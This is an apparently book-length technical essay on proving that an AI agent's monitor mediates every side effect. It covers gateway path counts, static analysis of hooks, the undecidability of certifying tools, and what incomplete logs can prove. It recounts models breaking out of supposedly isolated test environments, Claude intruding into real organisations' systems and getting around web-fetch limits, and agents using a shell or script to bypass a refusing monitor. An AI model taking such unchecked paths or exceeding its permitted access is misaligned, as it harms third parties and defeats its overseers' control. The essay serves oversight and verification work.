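A direct way to support a coverage claim is to list every path and check that each reaches the monitor. Son did this for Governed MCP, the gateway in the Anima OS kernel. Anima OS runs agents as WebAssembly, portable code that can affect things outside its sandbox only through functions the kernel supplies. These *host functions* cover files, the network, memory and calls to MCP tools.

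The first version of the paper, from April 2026, counted 123 paths and reported that all of them went through the gateway. Son generated the list of paths from the definitions of the 15 host functions Anima OS had at the time, with a separate path for each combination of argument types and each error branch that led to a side effect. Son then put a counter in the gateway's entry point and ran every path. The test passed if each path raised the counter exactly once.

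The revision of July 2026 withdraws this claim and reports a new count of 59 paths.

| Interface | Paths | Governed | No verdict needed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 (read-only) | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 (touch no governed resource) | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The gateway mediates 43 paths (15 + 20 + 8). Ten others need no verdict, which leaves six system calls that reach a governed resource without passing through the gateway. Two send or receive messages, and four store or retrieve data. Son lists these six as a limitation, plans to close these gaps, and until then claims complete mediation only for host functions and MCP tools.

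The new list is shorter than the old one but covers more of the system. Son generated the first list from the sandbox's interface, so it could contain only paths that start at a host function. It included no system calls, so testing its 123 paths more thoroughly would never have revealed the six open ones. Under the first version's threat model, a sandboxed agent can't make system calls, so the gap matters for programs that run outside the sandbox, including any that work on an agent's behalf.

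### Why 43 of 59 is not a 73% guarantee

Dividing 43 by 59 gives 73%, but the gateway would stop 73% of forbidden effects only if agents picked their paths at random and used each equally often. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model used the shell after its file tool refused a write. If one path is unchecked, an agent that keeps trying can use it for everything the checked paths refuse.

Suppose the office has one checked route to the bank and one unchecked route, so half of its routes are mediated. If it adds eight more checked routes, the share rises to 90%, but the script can still pay the fourth invoice through the unchecked one.

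The percentage also depends on how finely the author divides the paths. The first version of Son's paper split each host function into about eight paths. If the revision had also split each of its 43 governed paths into eight, it would have reported 344 mediated paths out of 360, or 96%, with the same six system calls open.

A count is more useful when the owner reads it separately for each effect class. For the class "calls to MCP tools", Son's test found all 20 paths governed. For "messages sent by any program on the machine", at least one path is open, so the gateway can't guarantee any rule about such messages. To enforce R2 on Anima OS, the office would have to check whether any of the six open calls could lead to a payment, for example by sending a message to a banking program.

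The ten exempt paths also need to be checked again. Someone exempted them after judging that three host functions only read and that seven system calls touch nothing the gateway governs. But a read-only function can still matter for rules like R3, which depend on what the agent has read.

The gateway can refuse calls on a governed path, but it may not refuse every dangerous call. Son tested the gateway's decisions separately on 101 tool calls, and the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones. Its model-based check also lets a call through with a warning if the model is only moderately confident that the call is dangerous. Even a perfect list of paths would not prevent these authorization errors.

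All of this evidence comes from Son, who wrote the operating system, the gateway and the test, and so decided both what to build and where to look for gaps. The published correction makes the new count more credible than the old one, but an outside team might draw up a different list. The list also goes out of date because, according to the first version, any new host function or error branch requires a new list. Anima OS grew from about 86,000 lines of code in the first version to about 286,000 in the revision. It now has more instructions than GCOS III, which Anderson already thought too big to analyse completely.

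### Analysing the code

A test exercises only the paths the tester thought of. A program that analyses the source code can look for every place where an operation might happen without a check. Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger applied this method to the Linux kernel in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002).

They studied Linux Security Modules, the same framework of hooks that Hi-Fi later used for recording. Developers had placed the hooks by hand throughout the kernel's code, and a single sensitive operation without a hook would break complete mediation. The researchers used CQUAL, a tool that lets a programmer attach extra labels to the types of variables in C programs and then checks that the labels are consistent. Their method has four parts:

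1. Every variable that refers to a controlled object, such as a file, starts with the label "unchecked".
2. An authorization hook changes the label of the object it examines to "checked".
3. Every function that performs a controlled operation accepts only "checked" objects.
4. CQUAL reports an error wherever an "unchecked" object could reach such a function.

The office's payment program could use the same labels. In this sketch, `check_rules` applies R1 and R2, then either rejects the payment or returns a checked version of it.

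```
pay(p):
    q = check_rules(p)     # p is unchecked, q is checked
    send_to_bank(q)        # accepted

retry(p):
    send_to_bank(p)        # error: p is unchecked
```

The mistake is in `retry`, which might run only when the bank's reply gets lost, so a tester could make a thousand ordinary payments without triggering it. The analysis finds the mistake without making any payments, because it examines the code of `retry` whether or not that code runs.

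Zhang and colleagues found a real flaw of this sort in the code for locking files. A program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel looked up the file for that number and ran the hook on that file, but then passed the number, rather than the file, to the locking function, which looked it up again. Between the two lookups, another part of the same program could make the number refer to a different file, so the kernel would check one file and lock another. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the flaw because both lookups would return the same file. CQUAL reported an error because the second lookup produced a new object that no hook had examined.

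This is the gap between check and use again, and it shows that code analysis can provide evidence for the binding premise as well as for coverage. Such analysis would also flag the problem with the office's queue file if the bank program had to treat whatever it reads from the queue as unchecked.

The method also has limits. The researchers had to list the controlled objects, and the analysis can't detect a missing check on an object they left out. It establishes that some hook ran but not that it was the right one, so it could accept a write to a file after a check for permission to read it. C also lets programmers convert values between types in ways that can hide an object from the analysis. Because the analysis considers paths through the code that no real run would take, it can raise false alarms that people have to examine.

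Son relies on the Rust compiler for a coarser guarantee. The function that carries out a tool call is visible only within its own crate, the unit of code that Rust compiles as a whole. Code outside the crate that calls the function directly won't compile. Code inside the crate can still call it and skip the gateway, so somebody has to inspect that code or add labels like those in the Linux study.

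Analysis of source code also assumes that the machine does what the source code specifies. Anima OS confines agents with a compiler called Cranelift, which translates WebAssembly into machine instructions. Son notes that researchers have found errors in Cranelift that could let a program escape its sandbox. Such an error would open a path that appears nowhere in the gateway's source code, so the analysis would miss it.

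### Tools that nobody has analysed

The office would like to certify each new tool before an agent uses it. David and colleagues prove that no program can determine from the code, for every tool, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Their proof is by reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop.

Suppose a certifier $V$ always gives an answer and is always right. Take any program $M$ and any input $x$, and build a tool $T_{M,x}$ that does two things:

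1. It runs $M$ on $x$ within its own memory, without any outside effects.
2. If $M$ stops, it attempts to pay 5,000 euros to a stranger.

The tool reaches its second step only if $M$ stops, so

$$T_{M,x}\text{ attempts a forbidden payment}\iff M\text{ halts on }x.$$

We could find out whether $M$ halts on $x$ by giving $T_{M,x}$ to the certifier. The certifier would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and every input.

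Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that this is impossible. Suppose a program $H$ could decide whether any program halts on any input. We could then write a program $D$ that takes another program's code and runs $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ outputs no, $D$ stops. When $D$ receives its own code, it therefore halts exactly if $H$ outputs that it doesn't. $H$ is wrong about $D$, which contradicts the assumption, so neither $H$ nor $V$ can exist.

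The theorem rules out a method that works for every tool, but people can still certify particular tools. An engineer can read a short `pay_invoice` function and confirm that it only makes one payment. An automatic certifier can also be useful if it is allowed to return "don't know". The Linux analysis similarly reports every place where a check might be missing, even though some reports are false alarms. A cautious office could reject every tool that its certifier can't certify, but it would lose many harmless tools, and probably most large ones.

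A certifier can't in practice follow a tool through all its possible states until one repeats. Real computers have finite memory, so this is possible in principle, but a tool with only 1,000 bits of memory can have $2^{1000}$ states, far more than any computer could go through.

The theorem is about what a tool will *attempt*, but the office only needs to know whether an attempt can succeed. The office can therefore confine the tool to a sandbox whose only exit leads through the monitor. The monitor can then refuse the payment of 5,000 euros whenever the tool attempts it, so the office doesn't need to predict whether $M$ halts.

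Confinement also reduces inspection, because once the office has established that one sandbox is closed and that the monitor works, it can run many tools there without analysing each new tool and update. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the sandbox and the monitor are particular programs that their designers can keep simple enough to analyse. But the evidence has to show that the sandbox is actually closed, not just designed to be.

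### What a test run can show

Like Li and colleagues, testers of a sandbox or monitor can use scripted runs to check whether anything blocks an action, and real-model runs to check whether a particular model attempts it. Scripted runs are better evidence for a coverage claim. A single successful attempt proves that a path is open, even if a model would rarely take it. But a refusal shows only that something stopped that particular request. A filter may have rejected the way the script spelled a command, and another spelling might get through.

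A failed attempt may also have nothing to do with the monitor. If a script can't connect to an outside server, the sandbox may be closed or the server may be down. The tester should confirm that the same request works from a machine that is supposed to have access, and should also look for the effect at its target, for example in the server's own records.

Real-model runs are useful for estimating how often a model takes a path that is known to be open, but small samples say little even about that. Suppose a model uses the path in all five of five runs. By Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, the lower end of the 95% interval after $n$ successes in $n$ runs is

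$$\frac{n}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For $n=5$ this is $5/(5+3.84)\approx 0.57$. Five successes out of five are therefore consistent with a model that uses the path only 57% of the time. By the same method, a model that never used the path in five runs might still use it up to 43% of the time.

Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly. If a model uses an open path with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it never uses the path in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when $p=0.01$, which takes 299 clean runs. At a rate just below 1%, an agent that does 5,000 jobs a year would still be expected to use the path about 50 times.

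These calculations assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. A new model or system prompt can change the rate, and an attacker who controls what the agent reads will look for inputs that make the model take the path. Even a million clean runs would be evidence only of how the tested model behaves, and a different model could still take the path.

### Test environments that were not closed

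In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments had a path to the internet that nobody responsible for them knew about. The environments were for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and in three incidents Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations.

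Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Neither company knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything either. Every prompt said there was "no internet access", so someone reading the transcripts would have found the assumption stated as fact, but a model's instructions can't serve as evidence about the network.

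Anthropic's review also illustrates why running real models is a poor way to test isolation. It covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found break-ins in six, about one in 23,500. This isn't the rate at which models used an open connection, because some runs may not have had one and a model might have used the internet without breaking into anything. But someone who watched a few hundred runs for harm would probably have seen none and might have concluded that the environments were closed. A script that tried to contact an outside server from each environment could have found the open connection at once. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths before the tests among the measures that would have helped.

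The first review was itself incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, explains that the July scan covered the transcripts in which the company believed internet access was possible. It missed another set in which access turned out to be available too. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so at least one open environment had gone unnoticed for six months or more. As with Son's 123 paths, the people checking based their list on what they already believed about the system, and the error was in something they had not listed.

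Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it still comes from transcripts. A script that contacted an outside server without printing the address might leave no sign in a transcript, whereas records from the network equipment would show the connection. Transcripts can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

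Inspecting the network settings would not have caught every failure of this kind. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also assumed that its environment was closed, but its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. A simple connection test would have found Anthropic's open path but would probably have missed OpenAI's flaw. Finding an unknown flaw requires analyzing the isolation software itself, which is why Anderson wanted that software to be small.

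Unauthorized actions on the internet don't always indicate a failure of isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, but they didn't expect the actions it took.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) also mostly concerns limits on what a model may do online, rather than environments that were supposed to be offline. In some of the cases it describes, Claude got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, so those limits did not determine which pages it could reach. In others, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or reached data that a website had restricted. Some of these sites belonged to US government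 agencies. Anthropic describes the effects of the cases found so far as minimal.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This replaces a limit on one tool with a limit on every program in the environment. Testers can also check with a script that the environment has no internet access, both before each evaluation and whenever someone changes the network.

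## What an incomplete log can still prove

An office that discovers an open path to its bank account can close the path, but it still has to interpret its earlier logs. It may also leave some paths open if its agent needs a shell. In both cases the log may lack some effects, but it can still prove some things. For example, the three payments in the afternoon's log prove that the agent spent at least 1,340 euros, whatever the script in line 8 did.

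Assume that every event in the log happened in the logged order, and that the log's only defect is that some effects may be missing. Whether the owner can use the log to prove a claim about the world then depends on the claim's form.

Engineers have the same problem when a spacecraft or a sensor sends its records over an unreliable connection. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that two questions motivate much of this research: which rules does a given kind of loss leave unaffected, and for which rules can we trust the monitor's verdict despite the loss? *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats a lossy record as complete may miss a violation or report one that never occurred.

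### Kept, broken or undecided

Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, deal with gaps in a record by considering every trace that could have occurred in them. The same idea works for the office. Write $L$ for the log and $E(L)$ for the set of all effect traces that could lie behind it. Each trace in $E(L)$ contains the logged events in their order, plus any events that might be missing. There are three possible verdicts on a rule:

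- *Kept*, if every trace in $E(L)$ satisfies the rule.
- *Broken*, if every trace in $E(L)$ violates it.
- *Undecided*, if some traces satisfy it and others don't.

The third verdict is unavoidable. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of machines, such as drones, that report to a central monitor while an adversary suppresses some of the reports. It proves that, for violations that show only in the combined reports of at least two machines, no monitor can avoid false verdicts, always reach a decision and always answer by a deadline all at once.

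The proof compares two runs that look the same to the monitor but need different verdicts, such as the office's afternoon with a hidden payment and the same afternoon without one. A monitor that must answer yes or no by six o'clock will be wrong about one of them. It can avoid the error by answering "undecided" or by waiting for the bank statement.

The researchers tested this on a swarm of four drones with nine incidents for the monitor to find. A central monitor that used whatever reports arrived and could answer only yes or no gave a false all-clear three times. Their design, which can also answer "unknown", never did. It numbers each machine's events, so a monitor that holds events 5 and 7 can detect that event 6 is missing. Each machine also regularly reports its highest number so far, because losing its last event would otherwise leave no gap in the numbering. In one test, leaving out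 these reports cut traffic by less than 7%, but the monitor then gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 checks.

If the harness numbers its entries and then loses one because the disk is full, the office can detect the loss from the gap in the numbers. Numbering doesn't help the office detect a payment that the script makes directly, because that payment never gets a number. Kekatos and colleagues assume that each machine reports all of its own activity, and they note that detecting a machine that doesn't requires an independent witness. For payments, the bank's statement can serve as that witness.

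### Which claims survive

Some verdicts are reliable even if events are missing. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) calls a verdict *trustworthy* if reaching it on the damaged trace guarantees that it is also correct for the original. For example, finding a certain event in the damaged trace confirms the claim that it eventually happens, since losing events can't create one. The event's absence doesn't refute the claim, because the event may have been lost.

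They also prove that if a verdict is trustworthy when one event may be missing, it is trustworthy when any number may be missing. The office can therefore use this kind of verdict without knowing how many effects bypassed the monitor.

A log is often complete for some kinds of event but not others. The office's log may contain every approval, because approvals pass through a single system, but lack some payments. The rule below covers such cases. It follows from the definitions above but is not a published theorem.

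For a given claim, call a kind of event *harmful* if adding one such event to a trace can make a true claim false, and *helpful* if adding one can make a false claim true. Then:

- If the claim is true of the log, and the log is complete for every harmful kind of event, the claim is true of the world.
- If the claim is false of the log, and the log is complete for every helpful kind of event, the claim is false of the world.

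We can prove the first part by starting with the log and inserting the missing events one at a time until it equals the true effect trace. None of the missing events is of a harmful kind, so no insertion can make the claim false, and the claim is therefore still true of the true trace. The second part has the same proof with "true" and "false" exchanged.

R1 forbids a payment without an earlier approval, so payments are harmful and approvals are helpful. A clean verdict requires a complete record of payments, because a payment missing from the log might have had no approval. Missing approvals can't make a clean verdict wrong, but they can produce a false violation verdict, because a payment that looks unapproved may have had an unlogged approval.

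The table applies the rule to common forms of claim.

| Claim | To prove it true, the log needs every | To prove it false, the log needs every |
|---|---|---|
| X happened | (one logged X is enough) | X |
| X happened at least $n$ times | ($n$ logged X's are enough) | X |
| X never happened | X | (one logged X is enough) |
| X happened at most $n$ times | X | ($n+1$ logged X's are enough) |
| No payment came without an earlier approval | payment | approval |
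| Every opened ticket was later closed | opening | closing, and the run must be over |
| Payments minus refunds came to at most $n$ euros | payment | refund |
| Each approval was followed immediately by its payment | event of any kind | payment |

A final verdict on the tickets has to wait until the run is over, because an open ticket may still be closed later. Xiao and colleagues' monitor treats an unmet duty as pending during the session and reports a failure only if the session ends without the required action. While the run continues, a clean verdict is also provisional, because it covers only the tickets opened so far.

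The row about refunds shows that a logged excess doesn't always prove a violation. If the log shows payments of 2,200 euros and no refunds, the agent has broken a 2,000-euro limit on total payments. It may still have stayed within a 2,000-euro limit on net spending, because an unlogged refund of 300 euros would bring the net to 1,900.

Missing entries most easily undermine claims about which event came immediately after another. If events of any kind may be missing, the log can neither prove nor disprove such a claim, for example that a payment came immediately after an approval. If the two are next to each other in the log, an unlogged file read may have come between them. If the log shows a file read right after the approval, an unlogged payment may have come before the read.

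If a rule has exceptions, proving a violation also requires showing that none of them applied. In an example from *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011), a hospital may send a patient's health information to someone only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented earlier. A logged disclosure to an insurer is a violation only if there was no consent, so the auditor needs a complete record of consents to prove a violation.

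When the log leaves a policy undecided, their algorithm checks everything the log can settle and returns a *residual policy*, which lists the conditions that remain to be checked. An extension of the log satisfies the original policy if and only if it satisfies the residual one. For R2, the office's limit of 2,000 euros on total payments, the condition left after the afternoon is that all other payments came to at most 660 euros, which an auditor can check on the bank statement.

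### The office's three rules

R2 becomes decidable if something limits what the agent can spend without being logged. Let $S$ be the logged total and $C$ the most that the agent could have spent by all unlogged routes together. The true total $T$ then satisfies

$$S \le T \le S + C.$$

With a limit of $B$ euros, the agent kept the rule if $S + C \le B$ and broke it if $S > B$. Otherwise, we can't tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule.

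Suppose the script could reach one company card, which the bank caps at 500 euros. The log shows 1,340 euros, so the true total is at most 1,840 and R2 holds. If the script could reach two such cards, the total could be as high as 2,340 euros, and R2 is undecided because the log doesn't show whether the agent used either card.

One card statement may be enough for the auditor. If it shows that the card paid out at most 160 euros, the total is at most 1,340 + 160 + 500 = 2,000 euros, so R2 holds whatever happened on the other card.

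This result depends on how far the logged total is below the limit. Kauffman and colleagues' classification would not produce it, because they ask whether a verdict is safe for every possible trace, including one where the logged total is exactly 2,000. The result also requires the cards to be the only unlogged way to pay, and the bank's cap to apply to total spending over the same period as R2, since a cap of 500 euros per purchase would not limit the total.

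If the office wants R2 to hold every afternoon, it can lower the monitor's own limit from $B$ to $B - C$, which is 1,500 euros with one card and 1,000 with two. This leaves less to spend through the checked path. With two cards, for example, the monitor would have refused the third payment, which brought the logged total from 740 to 1,340 euros.

The caps don't help with R1, because a single unapproved payment of one euro breaks it. The log proves only that the three payments in it had approvals. To determine whether R1 held for the whole afternoon, the office needs a record of every payment, for example from the bank and card statements, and has to match each payment with an approval.

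If a statement shows a payment with no logged approval, the manager may still have agreed to it by telephone. The office can remove this uncertainty by rewording R1 so that only an approval recorded by the monitor counts. The record of approvals is then complete by definition, and any payment without a recorded approval is a violation. But this means a payment the manager did approve will sometimes count as a violation.

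To break R3, a program has to get hold of a customer file and then send it to an outside address, so R3 holds if either step can be ruled out. R3 is undecided if the script could read the customer folder and use the network. If the script's account had no permission to read the folder, and the agent had no earlier copies or other access to the data, R3 holds even if the script could use the network.

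A cap on upload volume is less useful for R3 than a spending cap is for R2, because sending even one small file violates R3. However, a log entry showing that the agent emailed a customer file to a stranger proves that it broke R3, whatever else is missing from the log.

### Where the gap begins

Some parts of the afternoon's log are more doubtful than others. The log is complete up to line 8 if the agent can get around the monitor only by running a program, can start one only with `run_command`, and had none left over from an earlier session. All three rules held until then. Under the same conditions, the log of a session with no `run_command` call is complete.

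Kekatos and colleagues use this idea in their drone monitor. They define the *evidence frontier* as the latest time up to which the monitor has all the evidence, and the monitor's verdicts apply only up to that time. To test this, they destroyed a relay station along with reports it had not yet forwarded. Monitors whose verdicts applied up to the present gave a false all-clear in all six runs of each configuration. Monitors that stopped at the frontier gave none, but their verdicts were a few time steps old.

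So the office can prove that R2 held until the script started, but not that it held all day. The frontier doesn't move forward again until every process the script started has ended and no other program can run anything the script left behind. Even then, the office can't determine whether R2 held during the hours in between without evidence from another source, such as the bank.

### Requests and named interfaces

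If the office can't prove that the agent kept a rule, it may still be able to prove one of two weaker claims.

An incomplete log of an agent's actions can still support some claims about what the model requested. The harness has to read every tool call to carry it out, so it can log every request even if scripts bypass the monitor. If the log also includes calls from sub-agents, the owner can conclude, for example, that the model never called `pay_invoice` for more than 600 euros.

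Requests are useful evidence about a model's behaviour. If a hook blocks a model's request to pay 5,000 euros to a stranger, no money moves, but the owner learns that the model tried to make the payment. The absence of such a request doesn't prove that the model didn't try, because it could have used a script instead.

The other claim is about what happened through a named interface, for example that payments made through `pay_invoice` totalled 1,340 euros. The log only has to be complete for that one tool, which a hook can ensure. The claim still depends on the binding, translation and record premises.

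Without the words "through `pay_invoice`", the owner would be making an unproven claim about the whole bank account. A dashboard that shows "total spent: 1,340 euros" leaves those words out. "At least 1,340 euros" would be correct even if money could also leave the account by paths the log doesn't cover.

### What recorded runs allowed researchers to conclude

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied rules like R1 to existing recordings of agent runs. The recordings came from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each build up harm through a chain of ordinary-looking calls. The study's five rules require approval before risky actions such as deletions, payments and sending data out.

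The monitor flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks. In the AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

The high rate of false alarms comes from the recordings. A violation verdict on a rule like R1 depends on the record of approvals, and the researchers found no explicit approval in any of 6,899 AgentDojo runs. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so nobody could approve an action after the agent proposed it. The monitor therefore treated every risky action as unapproved, including payments the user asked for in that first message. As the researchers point out, a simple list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. We can conclude from the recordings that the agent took a risky action, but not that it acted without permission.

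A monitor can also miss approvals that are in the recording. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent has to ask the customer before changing anything. The customer gave written permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, but none of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool. A monitor that checked only tool calls would find no approvals and would wrongly treat those changes as unapproved.

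None of the attack recordings has real timestamps, so the researchers couldn't use them to test a rule such as "no export unless the consent is less than 24 hours old" and wrote their own example logs instead. A log that records the order of events without their times can support R1 but not a version of R1 in which approvals expire.

The STAC result is also about requests rather than effects. The benchmark withholds the final, harmful call of each attack, and the monitor evaluates it as a proposed call. A flag shows that the monitor could detect the dangerous request, but doesn't show that any harm occurred or that blocking the call would have prevented it.

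To check their verdicts on STAC, the researchers ran four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked algorithm. All four flagged the same 347 attacks. Their agreement is strong evidence that they applied the rules correctly, but it can't show that the recordings were complete, because all four used the same recordings.

The study also shows that the monitor relies heavily on the log having no false entries. For banking tasks, the researchers tried a more precise rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient's account hasn't appeared in earlier account data. This cut false alarms on harmless runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also cut detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. When they planted one line of text in the format of an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Accepting only accounts returned by a lookup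 the agent had made reduced this to zero without losing any detections. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the monitor.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future recordings contain twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval identifier and the state before and after the call. The harness has all of this information when it makes a call. Most of these fields would improve the record of the calls but would not show what a script does between them. The two state fields could show some of that activity. If the harness recorded the bank balance before and after each call, an unexplained drop of 5,000 euros between two calls would point to a payment missing from the log, though not to who made it.

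*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks rules against recorded calls and their results. Its main benchmark uses artificial tools that only do arithmetic, so the recorded calls include everything relevant that the agent did, and verdicts on the order of calls are sound. If the same method were applied to an agent with a shell, its verdicts would only be claims about what the agent requested.

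One of Elkoussy and Perez's rules has the same form as R1. It requires every file name, identifier or number in an agent's answer to have appeared in an earlier tool result. They tested it on questions about real software projects, partly to detect answers that models gave from memory. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or else refuse, the share of answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% were both correct and supported by the tool results. Most of the additional passes were refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain nothing to check. Similarly, the office's log satisfies R3 because it contains no `send_email` call that could break the rule.

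AgentLTL also shows why a logged refusal doesn't prove that an action never happened. In one of its modes, the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the same call through if the model repeats it. An auditor has to check the later log entries to see whether the model repeated the call.

### If agents rarely use the open paths

Someone could object that this is too strict because most agents don't try to get around a monitor, so if nothing looks wrong in the log, probably nothing went wrong.

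The conclusion may be true, but the clean log contributes little to it. Let $H$ be the event that the script made a hidden payment. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H\mid L)}{P(\text{not }H\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid H)}{P(L\mid \text{not }H)}\cdot\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

If the log would look the same with and without a hidden payment, the middle fraction is 1, and reading the log should not change the owner's confidence. Some logs are more informative, such as one that shows the monitor refusing a payment just before the agent started a script. But in general, evidence that hidden payments are rare has to come from elsewhere, such as test runs in which somebody also checked the bank account.

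An incomplete log can support an estimate of the probability that a rule was broken. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) reviews techniques for doing this when part of a program's trace is missing. For an agent, any such estimate depends on assumptions about what the agent does in the gaps, and its behavior there varies a great deal with the model and the setting.

AgentLTL measures compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run keeps. Without any intervention, average scores on the same tasks ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Blocking and warning raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.867 but lowered that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 0.874 to 0.829. Further training also changed the scores. An estimate for one model can therefore be wrong for another model, or for the same model in a different harness.

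An attacker can also change the numbers. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 28.9% of the 6,680 AgentDojo runs that contained planted instructions, and its harmless runs alone would have given no basis for predicting that figure. The estimate also has to rely on a measure of what happened, not on the monitor's alarms. In Kekatos and colleagues' study, 29.9% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o triggered no alarm, and these could be counted only because AgentDojo separately records whether each attack achieved its goal.

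The guarantee that the true total is at most 1,840 euros holds for every agent that could have produced the log, because it depends on the bank's cap and not on the agent's habits. It still holds if the office changes the model or an attacker takes control of it.

Estimates can still be useful. With two capped cards, the agent can exceed R2's limit by at most 340 euros that afternoon, and the office may reasonably accept that risk if tests suggest that its agent rarely uses the cards. R3 has no comparable bound because a single upload could contain every customer file the script can read, and the office would be relying on the estimate alone.
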